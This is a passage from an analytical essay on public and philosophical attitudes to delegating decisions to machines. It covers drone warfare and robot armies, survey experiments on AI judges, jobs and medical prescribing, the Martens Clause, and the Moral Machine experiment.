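The episode is also a useful test of what people dislike about the arrangement. If the simulation kills exactly as many people as bombing would but spares every home and hospital, anyone who cares only about results should prefer it. Someone who still prefers real bombs may have a principled objection, perhaps that people should at least have a chance to run, or that no government should kill its own citizens to keep an agreement.

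Captain Kirk objects to the simulated war because of its results. He thinks the simulation made war so tidy that nobody bothered to end it. He destroys the computers and argues that both planets now have a reason to make peace, because a real war would horrify them. His objection would no longer hold if the alternative to simulation were 500 years of bombing.

### Does cheaper war mean more war?

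Kirk's argument is a version of a common worry about drones. The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps call drones a "moral hazard" because they shield citizens and politicians from the risks of the wars they support. Gartzke also predicts that wars that risk fewer lives will be more frequent but less decisive, as the example of North and South suggests.

In a 2015 monograph for the US Army War College, Schulzke and Walsh tested whether safety for soldiers raises support for war. More than 3,000 Americans read about imaginary conflicts in which the United States used drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Support was higher for drone strikes, whether the aim was to fight terrorism, stop a humanitarian disaster, restrain an aggressor or help an ally. But the difference was modest, about as large as the difference between men's and women's support. It would probably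 change the majority view only if the public were closely divided.

Even that effect may be an overestimate. Leaders may choose drones when a conflict is especially dangerous for troops, so the choice of weapon could change what readers assume about the conflict. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020) repeated the study in three experiments that gave the weather as the reason for choosing drones or ground troops, and found no difference in support between the two. Since the ground troops would still have been in danger, this is evidence that sparing soldiers adds little to public support by itself.

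Drones could still make leaders readier to fight. Schulzke and Walsh cite evidence that politicians and commanders believe the public won't tolerate casualties. Leaders who believe this will feel freer to use drones, even if they are wrong about the public. In *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War*, Di Nucci argues that if drones do make war easier, concern for soldiers may not be the main reason. He points to domestic politics and international relations, using the Obama administration as an example. McMahan mentions one such reason, which is that a drone strike leaves no prisoners to detain.

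More frequent fighting might also be less likely to spread. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) asked national security professionals to respond to an imaginary crisis in which an enemy shoots down an American aircraft, and randomly varied whether it had a crew. The results supported his prediction that losing a drone provokes a more restrained response than losing a crewed aircraft. When Iran shot down a $130 million American drone in 2019, President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

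This restraint may not extend to a machine-only war over something important. A government can easily ignore the loss of one drone, but a government that has lost its whole robot army has to decide whether to give in or attack something else.

Even if replacing soldiers with machines leads to more wars, fewer people might die. Suppose a typical war kills 10,000 people, half of them soldiers. If machines replaced every soldier and civilian deaths stayed the same, the number of wars would have to more than double before total deaths rose. But if each side had to threaten civilians to win, civilian deaths might rise from 5,000 to 8,000 per war. Total deaths would then be higher than before if the number of wars increased by more than 25%.

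Some of the extra wars might be justified. McMahan thinks safer weapons could make countries more willing to stop a massacre, but also less afraid to start a war of aggression.

None of these experiments measures public reactions to a machine-only war. Participants judged American operations against human enemies, or the loss of a single aircraft. They didn't say whether they would support a war in which neither side risked soldiers, expect the loser to give in, or accept the result if their own country lost.

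### Armies that cannot refuse

Soldiers can also stop a war by refusing to fight it. McMahan worries that with enough machines, a small number of people could start and run a war without anyone else's consent. He and other philosophers have tried to persuade soldiers that they are wrong to fight in an unjust war, even if they follow the rules of war. That work would have little practical effect if governments no longer needed soldiers.

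The danger is greater when a ruler turns the army on the country's own people. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Robots under the plotters' control would not have refused. In a working democracy, parliament and the courts can still restrain a government that has a robot army, but they ultimately depend on armed people obeying the law rather than the ruler.

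Defenders of military robots reply that human soldiers commit atrocities that machines would not. A robot won't torture a prisoner out of boredom, anger, fear or a desire for revenge, because it feels none of these. McMahan points out that this advantage doesn't extend to remotely controlled weapons, since a human still decides when to fire them.

The reply is strongest for crimes that soldiers commit against orders. If a government orders its army to massacre a village, some human soldiers may refuse, warn the villagers or tell a journalist. Robots would carry out the order unless someone had programmed them to refuse, and a government that wanted the massacre could remove that programming. Replacing soldiers with robots is therefore safer under a government that tries to prevent atrocities and more dangerous under one that orders them. Even a tyrant would need engineers and technicians,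 who could refuse to cooperate, but finding a few thousand loyal technicians is easier than finding several hundred thousand obedient soldiers.

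## Why answers differ between people and between fields

People give different answers about different jobs, and they also disagree about the same job. In Bigman and Gray's studies, the gap between machine and human was more than twice as large for parole as for a successful operation. In the Nigerian drone experiment, about a third of participants kept the human pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians. The differences between jobs and the differences between people may need separate explanations.

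### Fields are easier to predict than people

In *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026) asked 589 Americans about 100 uses of AI. Five perceived qualities (risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and accountability) predicted 91.4% of the variation in how acceptable the uses were. This may be partly circular, because someone who finds a use unacceptable will probably also call it risky and unnatural. The figure also measures differences between uses, so it could be just as high if people disagreed strongly about every use.

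Nyilasy and colleagues found more support for AI enforcing rules than for AI setting them, but people within each group disagreed widely. Their answers on a 100-point slider had a standard deviation of more than 34 points in each group, so the type of task accounted for only about 3% of the variation between individuals. Participants' explanations also differed by task. Among those asked about enforcement, 35% mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% of those asked about setting the rules.

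Traits that predict who will object are hard to find. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, measured empathy, disgust, impulsiveness, appetite for risk and several other traits, and none consistently predicted whether people preferred computers to humans. Age made no difference either.

Political party matters more, but its effect has changed direction. Bansak and Paulson found that Republicans were far more likely than others to favour a human decision-maker. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Neither party's basic values can have changed that much in under two years, so people were probably reacting to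 the politicians and companies they associated with AI.

*Fears about artificial intelligence across 20 countries and six domains of application* (M. Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied attitudes to AI in six occupations, including doctors, judges and journalists. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* reports that fears among the more than 10,000 respondents varied substantially between occupations and between countries.

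### What people are used to

People might accept machines in some jobs simply because they are used to them there. Kramer and colleagues tested this with eighteen scenarios about decisions ranging from how closely a car follows the one in front to how long a convicted criminal spends in prison. In the prison scenario, a new country writing its constitution after a revolution must decide how to set sentences. Nobody has to dismiss existing judges, so a preference for humans can't just be a preference for keeping things as they are.

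In three surveys with 296 people in total, participants rated whether computers or humans should make each decision and which would make better decisions. The researchers told some participants that people could override the computer and others that they couldn't. Surprisingly, this made no significant difference to the ratings in any survey, even after the researchers added reminders.

That doesn't show that people are indifferent to human override. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 50 people, and a survey that small would usually miss an effect of a third of a standard deviation. Sele and Chugunova found a smaller effect than that, a seven-point rise, when participants could adjust an algorithm's output. Kramer and colleagues also averaged the answers over all eighteen scenarios, including one about choosing advertisements, where few people would care about an override.

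Familiarity was a better predictor. In 16 of the 18 scenarios in the second survey, people who had heard about or experienced computers doing a task were more likely to want computers to do it. The third survey confirmed this in only seven. The causation could also run the other way, since people who like computers may read more about what they can do.

Kramer and colleagues tested whether familiarity changes preferences by giving 177 people an article about kidney exchanges. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and someone has to choose which patients take part in each round. Participants gave their preferences before and after reading the article. On average, they moved 0.49 points towards computers on a five-point scale.

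The researchers had chosen kidney exchanges because few people knew about them and average opinion was close to neutral, so an article about criminal sentencing would probably shift opinion by less than half a point. No group read an unrelated article for comparison, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. But opinions on most of the other scenarios hardly changed, so the shift was not just a general increase in support for computers.

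### Familiar, or known to work?

The kidney article came in four versions. One mentioned that computers already ran some exchanges, another mentioned that computers were believed to have higher success rates than humans, a third mentioned both facts, and the fourth mentioned neither. The version with neither fact changed opinion more reliably than the versions with only one. Kramer and colleagues suspected that readers who got one fact noticed that the other was missing. But each version had only about 44 readers, so the pattern may be due to chance.

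They tested their explanation on another 154 people. Some imagined learning from a trusted authority that computers already ran kidney exchanges, and this moved them 0.78 points towards computers. Others imagined the authority adding that there wasn't yet enough data to show whether computers did better than humans, and they moved 0.29 points towards humans.

If people were just getting used to the idea, the added remark shouldn't have mattered so much. It seems more likely that they took the use of computers as a sign that computers were good at the job. Familiarity would then work mostly by easing doubts about performance. The remark might also have raised a doubt that hadn't occurred to them, as Kramer and colleagues think would happen if people were told there was no poison in their wine.

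### Working for an algorithm

Having a machine make decisions about you is very different from reading about one. Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv studied people's experience of such decisions in an experiment with more than 1,500 American workers, described in King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026).

In February 2023, researchers offered people on Mechanical Turk a choice of two small jobs. One paid $3 and supposedly required someone who was good at seeing the bigger picture, while the other paid $1. Either an algorithm or a member of staff then told each worker which job they had got. The researchers had assigned the jobs at random, and both involved rating the tone of eight comments by experts. Some workers read mostly positive comments about AI, some read mostly negative ones and some read about fashion.

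Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers whether algorithms should replace people in decisions about parole, food stamps, visas, police patrols and other public matters. Having had an algorithm as a boss had no detectable effect on their answers, whether it had given them the better job or turned them down.

Workers whose boss was an algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put less effort into the work than those with a human boss. One complained that "an algorithm doesn't know me personally", much as some patients fear that medical AI will overlook what is unusual about them. But a worker with a human boss made a similar complaint, that "Danielle has no idea who I am".

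The comments about AI did change opinions. Workers who read about its benefits were 12 percentage points more likely to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, while those who read about its risks were 8 points less likely. Even workers who were sceptical at first became more favourable to AI after reading about its benefits.

But the average change across all the decisions was small, with little change on parole and restraining orders. When Margalit and Raviv asked which comment was most convincing, 26% of those who had read positive comments chose one about AI's accuracy, and only 7% chose one about human judges being emotional or tired. These workers found AI's strengths more persuasive than humans' weaknesses, though distrust of politicians may make an AI government more attractive.

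### Do the two studies conflict?

Kramer and colleagues found that preferences follow exposure to computers, while Margalit and Raviv found that being managed by an algorithm did not change workers' politics. The apparent conflict comes mostly from the word "exposure", since both studies found that information changes opinions. Kramer and colleagues asked how much people had "heard about, or had experience with" computers doing a task, and their experiment used an article. That article was more like the comments that Margalit and Raviv's workers read than like the algorithm that assigned their jobs.

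The two studies also differed in how closely related their topics were. Kramer and colleagues' kidney article was about the same task as the question that followed it. Its effect on views about another medical task, prescribing medicine, was less than half as large. Margalit and Raviv looked for an effect of workplace management on views about parole and food stamps, which are much less closely related to it.

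Neither study shows whether direct experience of a machine doing a job changes people's views on who should do it. An experiment could randomly assign applicants for parking permits to an algorithm or an official and later ask them who should issue permits. It would need to continue beyond one small job, since people may need to see many good decisions before they trust a machine.

Using AI tools evidently doesn't make most people want AI to decide matters such as parole, though the American evidence is only a rough test without a control group. The share of US adults who have used a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in the summer of 2026, according to Rutgers. Yet fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure, and between 45% and 54% don't want it used in those decisions at all.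 Nearly half of the people who use AI every day are worried about it.

### One respondent's switching points

If information about performance changes minds, some people should accept a machine once it performs well enough. In *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, Chan and Kurtis (2026) designed an experiment to find out how well a machine would have to perform for each person to accept it, and how many people would refuse it however well it performed. They registered their plan in May 2026, before collecting any data.

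The planned study would have about 1,500 American adults in four groups of 375. Two groups consider autonomous weapons and two consider AI judges. For each subject, one group considers an AI that acts alone, and the other considers a version in which a person has to authorise each decision or can override it.

Participants first choose between the current human system and the AI when neither has a stated advantage (outcome parity). The researchers then make the AI 1% better in one respect, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. Anyone who still refuses gets offers of 40%, 50%, 75% and 100%. The smallest improvement a person accepts is their switching point. Someone who refuses every offer is a never-switcher.

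Participants go through these steps separately for three kinds of improvement, which for judges are public safety, equal treatment of different groups, and cost. Suppose Maria is in the group whose AI judges act alone. She prefers human judges when AI and human judges produce equal outcomes, and then answers as follows.

| What improves | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% to 100% | Maria's switching point |
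|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | No | No | Yes | | | | 10% |
| Equal treatment | No | No | No | No | Yes | | 30% |
| Cost | No | No | No | No | No | No | None |

Maria's objection to AI judges is about performance, because she would drop it for a 10% gain in safety. Her exact threshold is somewhere between 5% and 10%. No cost saving alone would make her accept AI judges. A follow-up question is how much worse the AI could be in one respect if it were better in another. For example, she might accept a 5% loss in equal treatment in return for a 20% gain in safety.

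Chan and Kurtis's strictest category includes only people who refuse every improvement in all three respects. These people come closest to having a principled objection, though some may just doubt the figures or fear that someone will hack the system.

The researchers can partly check this, because they also ask how much people agree with eight statements about AI in the field they considered. Some are about dignity and accountability, and others are about cyberattacks and escalation, which are worries about performance. They plan to average all eight into a "Moral Repugnance Index", so someone who fears only hackers would get a higher repugnance score. The answers to the separate statements will be more informative.

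Asking people to choose between options tests their principles better than asking whether they agree with a principle. Jungherr and colleagues measured principled opposition to autonomous weapons by asking people whether they agreed with three statements, one of which was that the weapons are "morally unacceptable". They point out that their questions are less suited to measuring opposition that depends on results.

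Individual switching points are also more informative than an average. In Bansak and Paulson's study, the average respondent needed an advantage of 8 percentage points in the crime rate to accept a bail algorithm. That average could come from a population in which nearly everyone needs about 8 points, or from one in which half need almost no advantage and the rest need a very large one. A government could satisfy the first population by improving the algorithm a little, but it would face lasting opposition in the second.

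Comparing weapons with judges will be harder because the improvements for weapons are military success, civilian protection and cost, and a 10% gain in military success isn't equivalent to a 10% gain in public safety. The share of people who never switch is easier to compare. But if that share is about a fifth in each group, the estimate of how much more oversight matters for weapons than for judges would have a margin of error of around eight percentage points.

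Participants in the experiment also decide what happens to $100 that the researchers have committed to an organisation opposing AI in the participant's field, such as Stop Killer Robots. They can cancel, halve, keep, raise or double the donation. Leaving it unchanged earns the largest bonus, 75 cents, so changing it is meant to cost them money. But only one randomly chosen participant's decision will count. With 1,500 participants, giving up 25 cents costs each of them less than a fiftieth of a cent on average, so the task adds little to asking for their opinion.

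Chan and Kurtis planned to collect the data in the second half of May 2026 but don't appear to have published results yet.

### Jobs people would keep for humans

Simon Friis and James Riley's *Performance or Principle* already makes a simpler comparison, covering 940 occupations. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, 2,357 American adults rated a sample of the occupations twice, first for AI as it is now and then for an AI that does the job better than a human at a lower cost.

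Respondents supported automating 30% of the occupations with current AI and 58% with the better AI. They found automating 12% of the occupations morally repugnant, meaning wrong whatever the benefits. Clergy had the highest repugnance score, 5.91 out of 7, and childcare workers were close behind. Administrative law judges and similar officials came fourth, at 5.62, while file clerks scored 2.17.

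Support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% with the better AI, but this is weaker evidence than it appears for Friis and Riley's conclusion that resistance in most occupations comes from doubts about performance. If none of the initial 30% lost support, the better AI gained support in two-fifths of the occupations that had lacked it (28 of 70 percentage points), and the other three-fifths still lacked it.

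Most of those remaining occupations, including bakers, sports medicine physicians and nuclear reactor operators, were not in the repugnant 12%, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article republished by the Shanghai university SUFE. Perhaps respondents didn't believe that AI could safely run a reactor, or wanted bakers to keep their jobs. The survey's two categories, objections to AI's performance and beliefs that only humans should do a job, leave little room for worry about unemployment.

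The exact ranking is also uncertain. The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation. If scores for an occupation typically vary by 1.5 points, each average has a margin of error of about 0.6, which is larger than the gap between clergy in first place and athletes in fifth. The survey is much stronger evidence that people object more to an AI judge than to an AI file clerk.

"Outperforming a human" hardly makes sense for athletes. A machine that runs 100 metres in three seconds is faster than any sprinter, but spectators want to see what a person can do. People may feel similarly about clergy, if part of what they want is another believer. But a fair verdict seems valuable whoever reaches it, so the high score for judges is better evidence of a moral objection to AI than the score for athletes.

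How a job is described can also change the answer. Friis and Riley list fraud examiners among the occupations where AI is capable but the public rejects it. Yet MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people tend to favour AI for detecting fraud. Both findings can be true if people like a machine that flags suspicious payments but don't want it to decide whom to accuse. In Friis and Riley's survey, 94% of respondents favoured using current AI to assist human workers.

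### When people prefer the machine

The remark about fraud detection comes from *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues that combines the results of 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than humans and the decision doesn't need to account for someone's personal circumstances. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when both conditions held, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise.

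The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for each combination of conditions. Its averages, which exclude eight outliers, are as follows, with positive numbers favouring AI.

| How people see AI's ability | Little need for personal treatment | Strong need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than humans | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| Less capable than humans | −0.47 | −0.36 |

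The right-hand column suggests that when people want personal treatment, greater ability doesn't make them more willing to accept AI. This is consistent with the experiments in which patients switched to a machine with a better record, because the table compares different decisions, while those experiments changed the machine's record for a single decision. A surgeon's patients may want personal treatment and still accept a machine that saves enough lives.

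The theory fits medicine best, since a patient can worry about being a special case. It fits lawmaking and war less well. Laws are general rules, so the theory predicts that people who think an AI legislature is more capable than parliament will support it. But someone could think that and still want a vote. People who judge an autonomous weapon are usually not its targets, so they have no special circumstances of their own for it to overlook.

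In *Not all AI is created equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 participants, drawn from two decades of studies ending in 2022, and found that consumers' aversion to AI had shrunk over time. The average aversion was 0.21 standard deviations, but it approached zero in the most recent years studied, especially when people judged how competent the AI was. People still reacted more negatively to AI in transport and public safety than in business. The general trend is therefore less likely to hold for driving, policing and justice, and the Chinese driving experiments found a large gap as late as 2025.

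The two meta-analyses differ on robots. Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger when it had a physical form, while Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative reactions to robots. The findings on familiarity also seem to conflict. Aversion fell over the years in which people were using more AI, but Qin and colleagues found stronger aversion in countries where more people use the internet. Those countries are also richer and better educated, so internet use itself may not explain the difference.

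Reactions may also depend on whether people have to live with the decision. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. It reports a strong preference for human advice in the second group. Most handover scenarios put respondents in the bystander's position. Riley gives a similar warning about his own survey, because people may become less comfortable with automation once it starts.

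### Human control and human misuse

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

"Human control" could mean a doctor who approves every prescription or a parliament that can switch off an AI lawmaker once every four years, and people who support it may disagree about which they want. The question also didn't require respondents to give anything up for control. An earlier question, asked in March by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), came closer. If AI were proven more accurate than humans at reading medical scans, 81% would want AI and a human to read them together, 14% only a human and 3% only AI. Respondents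 could reasonably expect the pair to do better than either alone, so even this question didn't force them to give up accuracy for control.

In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people over 60. Yet 41% of young likely voters told Rasmussen Reports that they would give AI control over most public policy. The two results are hard to reconcile, even allowing for the slanted introduction to the Rasmussen question. Young people may be unusually unhappy with both AI and politicians, in which case their answer depends on which of the two a pollster mentions first.

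Keeping a person in charge would not by itself address the more common fear about AI, which is that people will misuse it. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. A human override helps against an AI that goes wrong on its own, but it helps against misuse only if the person who controls it is trustworthy, and 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

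## Whether these intuitions show what is right

A survey can show that most people reject a handover, but not that they are right to. In the laws of war, though, public opinion may itself carry legal weight. The Martens Clause, which first appeared in the preamble to an 1899 Hague Convention, covers cases that no treaty mentions. Under the 1977 version, people in such cases are still protected by principles derived from established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". In 2018 Human Rights Watch argued that states should ban autonomous weapons because they would violate both the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

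Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can support a ban. Writing for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2017), Sparrow describes three readings. Powerful states usually prefer a narrow one, in which the clause only confirms that customary law still applies. In a moderate reading, it can help lawyers interpret existing treaties but can't prohibit anything itself. Human Rights Watch's argument depends on the broad reading, which treats the public conscience as a source of law. Applying that reading means finding out what the public conscience requires, and a poll is the obvious way to try.

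### Conscience or convenience?

Carpenter's survey found most Americans opposed to autonomous weapons, but Horowitz's 2016 experiment found less opposition when people read that the weapons were effective or protected American troops. He concluded that it was too early to say the weapons violate the public conscience. On the blog Duck of Minerva, Carpenter replied that his experiment had no bearing on conscience, because it measured when people will set their moral concerns aside for practical reasons. She compared it to asking people about torture when a bomb is about to go off. Some will approve of torture in that case, but this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it.

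Horowitz answered that he had never claimed to measure conscience, only whether context changes opinions. A question without context may record only what political scientists call a "non-attitude", an answer with no settled opinion behind it. In a real debate, politicians and campaigners will supply context, and opinions can then change a lot, as they did on same-sex marriage. He added that the clause does not restrict conscience to judgements that ignore consequences.

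Carpenter is right that a fall in opposition doesn't prove a change of moral view. Her own survey let people explain their views, and three of the four most common themes among opponents were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians", according to Good Authority. Supporters mostly wrote about protecting American lives, which she counts as self-interest, but that seems too harsh. A civilian who will never serve in the army but wants to keep soldiers alive is thinking of other people, and Strawser even considers it a duty to spare soldiers needless risk.

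Horowitz is right that a question without context isn't neutral, because respondents supply their own. In the Nigerian drone study, for example, people guessed that the autonomous drone was more dangerous to civilians. Anyone who opposes the weapon because of that guess should change their mind if the guess is wrong, and their conscience would be working properly if they did. Most participants chose the autonomous drone once they read that it was safer, so humanitarian information can also change people's answers. Horowitz's experiment couldn't show this because it was about military advantages.

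Neither survey could represent humanity's views, since both sampled only Americans. Sparrow adds that public opinion may shift so fast that nobody could say what the law was. He doesn't think experts are a safe substitute, because many live in the countries developing the weapons and have close ties to the military. He distinguishes "the conscience of the public", which is all a poll would reveal, from "public conscience", a term he would reserve for the conclusions of a wide and open debate in which people have to give each other reasons.

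This is a better account of conscience but a worse guide for a court, because the court would have to decide when the debate had ended and who had won. If the reasons give the conclusion its authority, even a large majority in a poll counts for little until someone has examined why people object.

ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) uses the Martens Clause to make an ethical case for human control, which avoids some of the legal difficulties. An ethical argument doesn't depend on a court accepting the broad reading of the clause, but it still requires some way to tell good intuitions from bad ones.

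### Balancing cases against principles

Reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice*, is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry of the same name. You start with your considered judgements, which are those you hold after careful thought, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise whichever you have less reason to keep, and continue until they agree.

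Suppose you judge that CompNet, the computer in Bigman and Gray's parole study, should not decide who leaves prison. You might explain this with the principle that only someone who can feel compassion may decide a prisoner's fate. But suppose you also accept a parole committee that just applies a fixed points table, with no room for compassion. You could reject the committee too, or change the principle to say that a person must answer for each decision.

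The new principle allows the committee and rules out CompNet acting alone. It also allows CompNet if an official signs every decision and takes the blame for mistakes. If that arrangement still seems wrong to you, the principle needs revising, or perhaps your objection to CompNet was weaker than you thought.

This method treats intuitions as evidence, but any of them can be revised. A quick answer in an online survey is hardly a considered judgement. Philosophers' intuitions, on the other hand, may be shaped by theories they have spent years defending. Surveys can help here by showing how people with no theory to defend judge the same cases.

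The method can also go wrong when the starting judgements are prejudiced. Someone who distrusts all machines could find principles to match and end up perfectly consistent. To show that this person is mistaken, a critic might look at where the distrust came from.

### Where an intuition comes from

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by explaining what caused it. *Debunking Arguments*, a teaching page from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, sets out the reasoning. If what caused you to hold a belief has no connection with whether it is true, you aren't justified in holding it, at least until you find a better reason. The belief may still happen to be true.

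In the Federal Reserve experiment, Americans were keener to let AI set interest rates when they read that a president from the other party had appointed Jerome Powell. Presidents from both parties had appointed him, and the researchers' choice of which one to mention is irrelevant to whether AI should set rates, so the extra support deserves no weight. Debunking an intuition in this way can weaken the case for a handover as well as the case against one.

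Bigman and Gray's explanation is much harder to turn into a debunking argument. Suppose people reject CompNet because they think it can't feel. If compassion helps a parole board to decide well or to treat prisoners with respect, the cause of their intuition is also a good reason for it. A debunker would have to show that compassion is irrelevant to parole, which is the moral question the argument was supposed to settle. Psychological evidence about what causes an intuition can't show by itself that the cause is irrelevant.

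If people accept a computer in some job merely because the idea is familiar, their acceptance is no evidence that the practice is right. If they accept it because they take its use as a sign that it works, they have some evidence, though perhaps not much.

Some debunkers go further and appeal to evolution. They might say that our ancestors had to judge other people's intentions to survive, so we distrust anything whose intentions we can't read. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, warns that such arguments can prove too much. Evolution presumably also shaped our belief that suffering is bad. Anyone who defends an AI surgeon because it saves lives relies on such beliefs, and so can't use evolution to dismiss only the other side's beliefs.

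Kahane also points out that these arguments assume moral truths that don't depend on our attitudes. If there are none, an intuition can't fail to track them. A critic could still object that an intuition is inconsistent or rests on a factual mistake, but not that evolution led it away from the truth.

### If machines already prescribed

Many objections to handovers might come from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is the current one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) cites a study of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. About 60% of the customers with reliable service preferred to keep it, and fewer than 6% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service the other group had. Among the customers with unreliable service, 58% also preferred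 to keep theirs, and fewer than 6% wanted the other group's.

Bostrom and Ord propose testing for this bias by asking anyone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who rejects both changes has to explain why the present amount is best. Their example is human intelligence. Many people think raising it would have bad consequences, but hardly any of them want to lower it.

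To apply the idea to medicine, imagine a country where machines have renewed prescriptions for 30 years. They make one dangerous mistake in every 10,000 renewals, while doctors would make three. With 50 million renewals a year, switching to doctors would raise the number of dangerous mistakes from 5,000 to 15,000. Most people would probably want a very good reason for doing that. Now suppose the same figures apply in our own world, where doctors do the job. Someone who opposes switching in both cases accepts 10,000 extra mistakes a year in our world but not in the imagined country, and should be able to explain why.

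One of several respectable answers is that switching in either direction is burdensome, because each country would have to retrain its staff and rewrite its rules. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of answer but point out that such burdens occur once, while the benefits continue.

A better answer is that the imaginary country knows from 30 years of records that its machines are safe. Even a perfect result in Utah's 250 checks per class of drug couldn't rule out a rate of dangerous mistakes 40 times the doctors' rate in the example. People who would refuse the machine in real life but keep it in the imaginary country may be responding sensibly to different evidence.

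Others may believe that patients are entitled to a human prescriber whatever the error rates. They pass the test if they would also bring in doctors in the imaginary country and accept the 10,000 extra mistakes. Their principle may be wrong, but they aren't just defending what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord say their test addresses consequences and can't fully deal with principles like this one.

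The example also differs from the cases Bostrom and Ord designed their test for, which involve quantities that can go up or down a little, such as intelligence or lifespan. Few values of such a quantity can be better than those just above and below, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them. But in most places machines renew no prescriptions, so the number can only go up. It also need not be a coincidence if zero is best, as it is for lead in drinking water. Replacing every prescriber would also be a very large change, and Bostrom and Ord concede that their test is less decisive about very large changes.

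Their "double reversal test" fits medicine better. Suppose that 90% of patients now get the right renewal on time. Half the doctors emigrate and the figure falls to 70%, so the country brings in machines that restore it to 90%. Years later the doctors return, and the figure would rise to 97% if the machines kept running. Hardly anyone would switch the machines off to get back to 90%. That reluctance is a reason to introduce machines even without a shortage, though by then the machines have a track record that new ones would lack.

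The philosopher Clarke (2016) argues that Bostrom and Ord overlook one way of defending the status quo and that their test is useful in fewer situations than they think. In the prescription case, the test mainly helps identify why someone objects. Someone who worries about the lack of evidence should welcome a larger trial, while someone who wants a human prescriber on principle will not care how the trial turns out.

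### Which pedestrian should the car kill?

The way researchers ask a question can make people appear to hold a moral preference that they would reject if they saw it stated. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) asked people around the world what a self-driving car should do when it can't avoid killing someone. Its 2.3 million participants made about 40 million choices, each between two accidents. They tended to save the young over the old, the fit over the unfit, women over men, and people of high social status over people of low status.

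Participants who thought the car should ignore such differences had no way to say so. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, therefore asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain directly how to program the cars. About half, chosen at random, had only two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse, and 87.7% of this group chose to save women. The other half could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did.

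Bigman told *Endeavors* ("Machine Morality", 2020) that people came across as more "reasonable, moral, and nice" in his study. But people may also give nicer answers because they want to look good. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, who ran the Moral Machine, add in their *Reply to Bigman and Gray* that the wording made equality attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't. They suggest that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would have described the third option just as accurately.

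Bigman and Gray tried a less flattering wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman later argued in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) that "treat equally" doesn't tell a car what to do. They gave 102 people a third option in which the car follows a definite rule, either staying on course, choosing at random, or alternating between the two kinds of victim. The table shows how many people chose the third option in each study.

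| Third option | Man or woman | Child or elderly person |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Follow a definite rule (average of three rules) | 89.5% | 41.2% |

The samples differed, so wording may not explain all of the change. Still, about nine in ten people or more wanted the car to ignore gender under every wording, while support for ignoring age fell by almost half. The 87.7% who saved women apparently used gender as a tie-breaker because they had to choose. The preference for saving children looks more genuine, since most people kept it even when they had a definite alternative.

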